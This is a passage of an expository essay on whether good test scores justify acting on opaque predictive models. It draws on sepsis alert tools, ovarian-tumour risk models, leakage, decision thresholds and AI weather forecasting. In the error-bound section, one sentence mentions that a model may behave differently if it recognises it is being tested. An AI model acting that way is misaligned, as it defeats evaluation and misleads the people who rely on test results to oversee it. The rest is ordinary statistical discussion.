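# Whether validated predictions can justify acting on recommendations from models whose reasoning is not understood

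## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

A predictive model is opaque if no person can follow, or state in usable form, how it gets from input to output. Large neural networks, which compute forecasts from very many learned numerical weights, are the standard example. Such models can forecast well on cases that were not used to build them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how statistical forecasts already guide decisions in hospitals, courts, schools and employment offices. Whether a good forecasting record justifies acting on a recommendation that nobody can explain is partly a statistical question and partly a philosophical one about what makes a belief or an action justified.

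Suppose a hospital has a neural network that estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next day. Its builders tested it on several thousand past patients whose records were not used to train it, and it did very well. Neither they nor the doctors can explain why it gives 4% for one patient and 40% for another. One morning it gives 40% for a patient who looks well, which under the hospital's rules triggers a recommendation to start strong antibiotics at once. The drugs carry risks, and the doctor on duty can find no sign of infection.

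### What the inference assumes

The case for starting the antibiotics is that the model predicts well, so the doctor should follow its recommendation. Between that premise and that conclusion lie five assumptions:

1. *The test score is sound.* The builders did not let the test patients influence the model, and they tested it on enough of them.
2. *Present conditions resemble the test.* Today's patients, equipment and usual treatments are close to those in the test records.
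3. *The forecast covers what the action would cause.* The doctor needs to know how this patient would fare with the antibiotics and without them. The chance of sepsis under whatever care past patients happened to get is a different quantity.
4. *Acting does not undo the forecast.* The patterns in the old records still hold once the staff treat patients according to the model.
5. *The outcome scored is the outcome wanted.* The test scored a diagnosis in the records, and the doctor wants the patient to get well.

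Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. For example, an inflated score can mislead even in a hospital where nothing has changed since the test. In the big machine-learning competitions, an organiser keeps the test data away from the contestants, but Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, point out that elsewhere analysts often police themselves and have direct access to the data used to score their models.

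A sound score can also mislead if it is used in conditions that differ from those behind its data. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, report that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. Risk thresholds that suit the old data then lead courts there to detain too many people.

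A forecast can also be correct and still not bear on the choice. As *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains, an algorithm that learned from outcomes under past decisions can't reliably estimate what a new decision would lead to if the decision affects the outcome. For instance, if doctors have always given a certain kind of patient antibiotics early, so that few of them developed sepsis, the model may rate such patients as low-risk. It would be a mistake to withhold antibiotics because of that rating.

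Acting on a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a judge who sets higher bail because a defendant is predicted to reoffend. The higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and the prediction then looks more accurate than it was. In medicine, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a prediction model can score well after doctors start using it and still harm patients, because its predictions are self-fulfilling. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly and those patients die, the deaths make the model look accurate.

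Optum's product ImpactPro helped decide which patients entered a programme for people at high medical risk. It was scored on how well it predicted the cost of their care. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that cost was a poor stand-in for need, so better forecasts of cost would not have helped. The mismatch arose partly because people have unequal access to care, so someone who is very ill but cannot get treatment costs little.

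None of the five assumptions is about whether anyone understands the model, and even a formula short enough to print on a card can violate all of them. Understanding may still matter because it helps someone check an assumption that the test did not settle. It would matter for another reason if reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, were false.

### What the test scores measure

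In a held-out test, a model's builders set some cases aside before training and score the model only on those, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training cases, and success on those cases therefore proves little. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes an example from his consulting work. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. It had 30,000 compounds of known structure. Of these, 5,000 chosen at random became the test set and the other 25,000 the training set. The resulting decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) was right on 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

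The data can also be split by time. In a project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles, Breiman trained a predictor on five years of data and tested it on the next two. This is closer to real use, where the cases to be predicted always come later. The predictor gave too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure.

Accuracy of this kind requires yes-or-no answers. For models that give probabilities, a common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher predicted probability than a random case without it. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 80% and 40% to two patients who developed sepsis, and 50%, 20% and 10% to three who did not. Pairing each patient who developed sepsis with each who did not makes six pairs, and the patient with sepsis has the higher probability in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or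 about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When the health-software company Epic released a sepsis tool in 2017, it claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 in an external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a different place, time or institution than its training data. Liu and colleagues add that the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. The AUC could have fallen because the original test was unsound or because the hospitals differed, and we can't tell which from the AUC figures alone.

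Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a model's output is 20% for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. If 35 do, the model is badly calibrated at that level, however well it ranks them. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women recruited some years after the training data ended, ADNEX ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.91, but its probabilities were too low overall. They added up to about 353 cancers, and 434 of the women had cancer, 23% more. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because the order of the women would stay the same, but no woman would then appear to need major surgery.

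### From a forecast to a recommendation

A recommendation is an action that someone picks by combining forecasts of what would follow each option with a ranking of the outcomes. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) sets out a formal version of this choice. A decision maker must choose an action *c* without knowing the true state of the world *s*, and a function L(*c*, *s*) gives the loss from each action in each state. A decision maker who has a probability for every state can choose the action with the lowest average loss, and one who has no probabilities can choose the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. A model can supply the probabilities, but people have to specify the losses.

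A common rule for using ADNEX is to give a woman the more extensive, "advanced" operation if her probability of cancer is 10% or more. Let *p* be that probability, B the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with cancer, and H its harm to a woman without. The operation is worthwhile on average when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × H. If B is nine times H, that means when *p* is above 0.1. So the 10% threshold amounts to a judgement that the benefit of treating one cancer properly equals the harm of nine needless operations. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds from 5% to 40%. So two competent clinicians can accept the same forecast of 20% for a woman and recommend different operations.

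Clinicians who disagree about the threshold can also disagree about whether the rule is useful. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX put 316 of the 894 women in the low-risk group. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, the rule spares the 296 of them with benign tumours a needless operation and misses the 20 with cancer. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, sparing 296 women offsets about 33 missed cancers, so the rule does better than operating on everyone. A clinician with a 5% threshold counts one missed cancer as much as nineteen needless operations. For that clinician, sparing 296 women offsets fewer than 16 missed cancers, so the 10% rule does worse than operating on everyone, and ADNEX would need a lower cut-off to be useful. The AUC is 0.91 in both cases. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject concluding from good ranking and calibration alone that a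 model can aid decisions about surgery.

### Three sources of opacity

People call a model a black box for different reasons. Burrell's 2016 classification, which Rodu and Baiocchi adopt, distinguishes secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical training, and the scale and complexity of the model itself. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, is opaque because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that its documentation suggests nothing too complex to follow, so disclosure would remove the opacity. Where the problem is a lack of training, users can get help from an expert, as when a doctor who cannot read a regression formula asks a statistician. Complexity is harder to deal with because it affects all users equally, including the model's builders. It is the source of opacity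 in the sepsis case and in most of the dispute about acting on unexplained forecasts.

Random forests, Breiman's favourite method, illustrate how a model can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer. Anyone can read a single tree. Breiman once showed one to a group of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials, and overheard a judge say afterwards that he had always known the people in one district were dragging their feet. Tracing how a hundred trees arrived at a majority is much harder. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. On one data set of letters, with 5,000 test cases, the single tree got 12.4% wrong and the forest 3.4%.

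### Breiman and Cox

When Breiman published these grades in *Statistical Science* in 2001, much of his case rested on differences of that size. He complained that most statisticians begin by assuming a formula for how nature generates the data and then check whether it fits. He preferred to treat nature's mechanism as unknown, and he made predictive accuracy on test sets "the criterion for how good the model is". The theory behind this approach assumes only that the cases are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski conjecture that Breiman meant the distribution from which future cases would also come, though he did not say so. If so, his argument assumed from the beginning that present conditions resemble test conditions.

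The Oxford statistician David Cox wrote one of the replies that the journal printed alongside the paper. He accepted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box is sometimes the better choice when the prediction concerns situations directly similar to those in the data. He thought short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting were probably examples, provided that people watched the predictor's stability and recalibrated it from time to time. But much prediction takes place under quite different conditions. Cox mentioned the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in the United Kingdom, and the effect on American cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He wrote that prediction in such cases becomes "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process.

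Breiman quoted this passage and answered, "I agree." He had just granted that when governments must decide on policy and the data are too thin for prediction, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with common sense and subject knowledge. He then wrote, "From here on we part company." He objected to Cox's apparent wish to confine black boxes to short-term forecasting, because they had become fundamental in fields such as pattern recognition.

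So the two men agreed on the point that matters most for recommendations. The X-ray question is about what would follow from an action, and many decisions in a hospital or a ministry have that form. But Cox wanted an understanding of the process in the world, such as how a disease spreads or how radiation causes cancer, rather than of the model's internal workings. A hospital can know a great deal about sepsis without understanding how its network works, and a ministry can read every coefficient in its economic model without knowing why the economy behaves as it does. Cox also did not think that understanding guarantees successful prediction. He cited rational action theory in political science, which as he understood it explains the past excellently but has failed to predict real politics.

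Later writers have tried to specify when a test record is enough to justify relying on a model. Rodu and Baiocchi give four conditions: someone can compare the forecasts with outcomes after the model goes into use, someone can correct the model quickly enough to matter, the people with a stake in it can bear the errors that accumulate meanwhile, and they can accept a model that may contradict what they believe. A high-frequency trading firm with large reserves meets all four. A family that entrusts its savings to a similar algorithm may not, because it cannot absorb the same losses or because it wants to know that the trades fit its beliefs about the market. Doboszewski and Elder, writing about astronomy, argue that scientists should trust an opaque method only where independent methods can confirm its results, and that where such confirmation is possible, there is little need to understand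 how the opaque method works. The doctor in the sepsis case can make a similar check by ordering a blood test. A ministry considering a national tax change has far fewer ways to check the forecast before it acts.

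## What a test on unseen data shows

A held-out test can estimate how often a model will be wrong in the future. Suppose the hospital turns its sepsis network's probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, tries them on a random sample of the patients it serves, and finds that 8% are wrong. The error rate over all such patients is probably close to 8%, and how close depends mainly on the size of the sample.

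### The error bound

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 makes this precise. Count each wrong forecast as 1 and each right one as 0, so that the measured error is the average of *n* numbers. Two conditions must hold: the test cases are independent draws from the population in which the hospital will use the model, and the builders finished the model before anyone drew them. The measured error then misses the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2 × exp(−2*n*ε²). Setting that probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

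ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2*n*) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's true error is within ε of the error measured on unseen data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives a bound for neural networks in this way.

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a test on 10,000 cases has a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, and a test on 100 cases has a margin of 13.6 points. These margins apply to averages. If 100 of the 10,000 test patients are pregnant, the error rate among pregnant patients has the 13.6-point margin. If 7% of the 10,000 have sepsis, the share of sepsis cases that the model misses is estimated from 700 patients, so its margin is about 5 points.

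Builders usually try many models and keep the best, which makes a lucky score more likely. Suppose they choose 1,000 candidates before testing, score them all on the same 10,000 cases and pick the one with the best score. To be 95% sure that no candidate's score is off by more than the margin, they can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the 1,000, which makes δ 0.00005. The margin grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

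The bound is too coarse for rare failures. After 300 trials without a failure, its margin is still almost 8 points. A sharper calculation uses the chance of *n* clean trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. A model that fails once in 200 cases would pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, and few archives hold that many cases of a rare disease or, in weather forecasting, of record heat.

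These calculations use only a list of right and wrong forecasts, so they don't require anyone to understand the model, and the margin is the same for a network with billions of weights as for a formula on a card. Nickel (2024) says in *No free delivery service* that the beauty of the method is that testers who control how they collect their cases can check a model without assuming anything else about the world. The sepsis network's opacity alone is therefore no reason to reject the bound. But the bound's conditions are demanding, and builders can breach them without noticing. The bound also assumes that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, which may not hold if the model recognises tests.

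### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information that a model would not have in real use raises its test score. In the simplest case, records of the same patient end up in both the training set and the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers that criticise the use of machine learning in 17 fields and together identify errors in 329 studies. Reviewers found problems in all 62 of the radiology studies they examined and in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry studies.

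Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. All of these findings were due to leakage, and without it the complex models did not do meaningfully better. Because nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers, Kapoor and Narayanan want scientists to fill in a standard sheet about how they built and tested each model. Such a sheet would have exposed the leakage in every case.

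In medicine, the doctor's own judgement often leaks into the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. In practice, the network would be used to help doctors make that judgement, before any ink was on the skin.

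The Epic sepsis tool had a similar problem. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, its first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals. Over the whole hospital stay, the tool ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. A doctor who already suspects sepsis gains little from a score based on signs of that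 suspicion in the patient's record.

The first version was a logistic regression, so it was opaque because of commercial secrecy, not complexity. Anyone with the list of inputs could have seen that it included antibiotics and asked when doctors order them.

### Using one test set many times

The 2.3-point margin for the best of 1,000 models assumes that the builders finished designing all 1,000 before scoring any. In practice, they use early scores to design later models, so the test set gradually becomes training data.

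An artificial example shows how much reusing test data can inflate a score. Suppose the outcomes are coin tosses, so no model can be right more than half the time in the long run. An analyst makes 1,000 models that guess at random and scores each on the same 10,000 test cases. The best will get about 51.6% right, which is within the margin. The analyst then reverses the guesses of every model that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 on each case. The vote will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only about 50% of new ones.

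According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if builders choose *k* models in advance and test them on *n* cases, the scores can be off by an amount on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If they use earlier scores to choose later models, the bias can reach √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*. Popular test sets have not lost their value as quickly as that formula allows. The paper attributes this to similarity among competing models, which means that a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score.

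The safest remedy is a new test set for every round. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for how many cases this requires. With a 2.3-point margin, a thousand rounds need 10,000 fresh cases each, or ten million in all. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues offer a method that needs less data because it limits how much analysts learn about the test cases from each query. The issue also arises with AI agents that propose changes to themselves. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the statistical guarantee holds only if the developers freeze each candidate version before they collect a fresh sample to test it. A hospital that buys a finished model and tests it once on its own patients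 already meets this condition.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose that in a hospital's records every patient with a certain infection has both a fever and a high white-cell count, and no other patient has either. A network that relies on temperature and a network that relies on the blood count will get the same test score. On a ward where most patients take drugs that lower fever, the first network will miss infections that the second catches. The builders cannot tell from the records which network they have.

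D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. They took procedures of the kind that companies use for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and the held-out scores stayed about the same. They then ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves in situations that matter in practice. Some compared a model's accuracy between groups of people, some used data from altered conditions, such as noisier images, and some changed one feature of a case to see how the output responded. In every application, models with similar held-out scores behaved differently on the stress tests.

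Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of unrepresentative data. If the hospital's records misrepresented its future patients, retraining the network on them would reproduce the same flaw, whereas retraining with an underspecified procedure can introduce a new flaw without changing the test score. Good performance in use therefore applies only to the particular set of weights that was used, and a vendor who ships an update with an identical test score has not shown that it will behave like the old version.

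None of this contradicts the error bound, which covers only patients like those in the test. D'Amour and colleagues also conclude that, because many models share the top score, builders can often choose one that passes the stress tests without losing accuracy.

### The Epic model in other hospitals

Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build a model and have to buy one. Liu and colleagues point out that the seller's performance figures usually come from a different population. External validation measures how well the model performs on the population the buyer serves.

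*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's tool. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the tool raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already given many of those patients antibiotics in time. The tool identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

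Epic's claimed AUC differs from this one partly because the two sides measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who thought Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. Timing also matters, since the AUC in the later Michigan analysis fell from 0.87 to 0.62 for the same hospital and model.

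But when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the same version at four American health systems and scored it the same way at each, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Both explanations for the fall are therefore partly right. The original figures measured something less useful than early warning, and the tool works better in some places than in others.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than the old formula, and each hospital system adjusts it to its own past patients. Across 227,091 hospital visits, this more complex model did better than the first version at all four hospital systems, with an AUC from 0.82 to 0.92. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders measured.

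Even so, the results at one site did not carry over directly to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan had to set the alert level at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At those levels, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The tool was already in use when the researchers tested it, and they warn that its alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Both are part of the definition of sepsis, so the extra orders could have made the tool look more accurate than it was. The researchers found no change in recorded sepsis rates, which makes a large effect less likely.

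### Antipsychotic drugs in five trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data on 1,513 people with schizophrenia from five clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs. The trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar information on each patient, which made the data unusually well suited to comparing different tests of a model. The researchers tried to predict who would be in remission after four weeks from 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50. It is the average of the share of patients in remission whom the model correctly identifies and the share of patients not in remission whom it correctly identifies.

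| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from one other trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

A held-out test catches the fall from 0.72 to 0.60, which is ordinary overfitting, but it can miss the further fall to 0.54. The models were already weak on held-out patients from their own trial, so the study does not show excellent models failing in a new setting, as is sometimes thought. It does show that a small, real advantage can vanish even between trials run under similar rules. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much, that the trials may not have collected the most useful information, or that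 outcomes may depend on details of each trial.

Another possible explanation, which Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) give in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, is that the models may have had too many inputs for the number of patients. The smallest trial had only 99 patients for the 217 variables. Other results fit this explanation. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of antipsychotic response that kept a balanced accuracy of about 64% to 66% when researchers moved them between a group with established schizophrenia and a group with a first episode of psychosis. Versions with eight or nine inputs did about as well. In *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, models from three Dutch organisations had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80, both at the organisation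 each came from and at the other two.

Some models predict well in new settings and others don't, and a model's readability is a poor guide to which will. Chekroud and colleagues' main models were regressions with weights anyone could inspect, and the first Epic model was also a regression.

### Judging a method over many populations

An external validation tests a model on only one more population, and patients at the next hospital may differ from that one too. Dominitz and Manski want to evaluate a forecasting method in advance, across every population it might plausibly be used on and every training sample it might have been given. For each possible population, they compute a decision rule's regret, which is how much worse its results are on average than those of the best action for that population. They favour the rule whose largest regret across these populations is smallest, a criterion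 called minimax regret.

In a simplified version of their medical example, a doctor must either watch a patient or treat aggressively. If the doctor watches, the patient's welfare is 1 without the disease and 0 with it. Aggressive treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects, so welfare is 0.8 with or without the disease. Treatment is therefore better when the chance of disease is above 20%. In the population that supplied the test data, 10% of patients like this one have the disease, but among the doctor's own patients the rate may be either 10% or 40%.

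If the disease rate is 10%, watching gives an average welfare of 0.9 and treatment gives 0.8, so treatment has a regret of 0.1. If the rate is 40%, watching gives 0.6 and treatment still gives 0.8, so watching has a regret of 0.2. The doctor could instead check how many of 20 similar local patients had the disease, and treat if five or more did. Following that rule sometimes leads to the wrong action by chance, and its regret is the welfare lost by the mistake times the probability of making it.

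| Rule | Regret if 10% are ill | Regret if 40% are ill | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Treat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Check 20 local patients, then decide | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A doctor who relies on the original test will monitor the patient rather than treat. If no local data are available, minimax regret favours treatment. A check on just 20 local patients cuts the largest regret to a tenth of what it would be without local data.

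Minimax regret is a less pessimistic criterion than guarding only against the worst outcome. If the two possibilities were 10% and 25%, instead of 10% and 40%, the largest regret would be 0.05 for watching and still 0.1 for treatment, so minimax regret would favour watching. A doctor who looked only at the worst average welfare would still treat, because that is 0.8 with treatment and 0.75 with watching.

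The method has its own drawbacks. Someone has to decide which populations are possible, and the method offers no protection for a population nobody thought of. A doctor who can put a probability on the 40% case may also reject the criterion, because if that probability is below one in three, watching gives better results on average. For models with many inputs, the calculations are not currently feasible, as Dominitz and Manski concede about a heart-attack model with more than 16,000 inputs.

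A reviewer of their paper objected that machine learning, even if it lacked rigour, had produced breakthroughs nobody could have imagined 15 years earlier. They replied that most of the credit belongs to more data, faster computers and new methods, and that they saw no reason to credit held-out testing. This seems too harsh, since builders need some way to tell which new methods work. But their narrower worry, that researchers publish the successful tests and hospitals then adopt models too early, fits the history of the first Epic model.

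### The problem of induction

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that experience supports conclusions about the future only if the future resembles the past, and that experience cannot establish this resemblance without already assuming it. Nickel applies the argument to held-out tests. Testers measure a model's errors on the test cases and infer its errors elsewhere, and another test of the same kind cannot justify that inference without circular reasoning. With enough cases, the margin in the error bound shrinks almost to nothing, but the bound still applies only to the population that supplied the cases.

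With some social data, tests can be unreliable even before conditions change. Film ratings, for example, come from people who chose which films to watch, often from a website's recommendations. Nickel took a standard set of 100,000 ratings and built 100 complete tables of predicted ratings for every user and film. All 100 tables matched the known ratings almost exactly and obeyed the same limit on how complicated people's tastes could be. Yet for half of the missing ratings, the largest difference between tables was more than 77% of the maximum possible. Holding back some of the known ratings as a test could not show which table was right.

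Nickel proves that this happens whenever tastes are complicated enough and most users have rated few films. His proof treats every table that fits the data as equally likely, so someone with good reasons to favour some tables need not accept the conclusion. It also concerns forecasts for all pairs of users and films, including films that a user would never choose. A website that only needs to predict ratings for the films its users choose can still test its model in the usual way.

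Practitioners cannot remove Hume's problem, but they can reduce how much they have to assume. A hospital can draw its test cases from the patient population it will treat, and run the finished model silently for a few months before anyone acts on its output. It can use those results to set the alert level instead of copying the seller's. It can also stress-test the model for likely changes, such as a new laboratory machine or a different mix of patients.

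After launch, the staff can keep comparing forecasts with outcomes. The ordinary error bound does not allow for repeated checks as data accumulate, but they can use confidence sequences, whose margins stay valid however often someone checks. The staff should also decide before launch what error rate would make them switch the model off. How much protection this gives depends on how soon the outcomes arrive. A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient had sepsis, whereas a government relying on a forecast of a pension reform's effect on poverty in old age may wait decades for the first results.

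## AI weather forecasts: acting on an opaque model that works

Weather forecasting offers the strongest case for acting on an opaque model's record alone. In the past few years, neural networks that contain no physics equations have outperformed the best physics-based models on most standard scores. Weather services have begun to use these networks, although nobody can say how one arrives at a particular forecast.

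### How the models work

A traditional weather model solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the usual recipe. The training data are about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather across the globe. From these data the network learns to turn the state of the atmosphere at one time, x(t), into its state a short time later:

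x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. For a longer forecast, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input, so a model with a 12-hour step needs 30 rounds to forecast 15 days ahead. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of three recent models. Google's GenCast has about 57 million learned weights, Google's FGN combines four networks of 180 million each, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 has 711 million.

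AI weather models are opaque, but much of the data they use rests on physics that people understand. Most are trained on ERA5, a reanalysis that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of current conditions.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark, began running an AI system called AIFS ENS operationally in 2025. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that leading forecasting centres are adopting AI weather models. These models appeal partly because they can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

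### How they score

Small errors in the starting conditions grow, so weather services run a model many times with slight variations. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and the share of its members that predict an event is used as the event's probability. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It is the average distance between the members and the observed value, minus half the average distance between two members drawn at random (the same one can be drawn twice). If two members predict 20 °C and 24 °C and the temperature reaches 24 °C, the average error is 2, half the average distance between members is 1, and the score is 1. A single forecast of 22 °C would score 2.

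*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of FGN), with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. It also includes the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services publish. The study counts a temperature as a record if it exceeded every temperature for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

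| Ensemble | Improvement in CRPS, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member predicted | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% | 68 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 139 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 11–21% | about 105 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 9–17% | 103 |

The statistical correction closes the gap in missed records, but the corrected ensemble then predicts far too many records. The AI ensembles miss few records and forecast about the right number. All the ensembles do worse when checked against 5,778 weather stations. About half of the records there were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles had predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. A town that treats the hottest member as its worst case will often underestimate record heat, whichever model it uses.

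### Why the record counts for so much here

Forecasters issue new forecasts at least twice a day and find out within days whether each one was right. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses less than one year of forecasts to check each model on about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each type of weather and each forecast range. Neighbouring places and consecutive days share the same weather, so these pairs are not the independent draws that the error bound requires. Still, forecasters would soon notice a model that had gone wrong in ordinary conditions.

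The laws of physics stay the same, and the atmosphere does not react to forecasts. Evacuating a town does not change the storm's path, so a forecast of that path is just as accurate whether people leave or stay. The town still has to weigh the benefits of evacuating against the drawbacks, but it can do that without knowing anything about the network.

Forecasters can also compare the network's output with that of a physics-based model, which works very differently. This is close to the independent confirmation that Doboszewski and Elder ask for, although the two kinds of model often start from the same data.

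The climate is warming, however, so the weather can move outside the range of the training data even though the laws of physics are fixed. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) notes that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. Warnings matter most on record-breaking days, and past forecasts include few comparable cases.

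### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They compared HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, with single forecasts from the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

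Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but HRES did better on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records, and the shortfall grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation and expected AI ensembles to share it.

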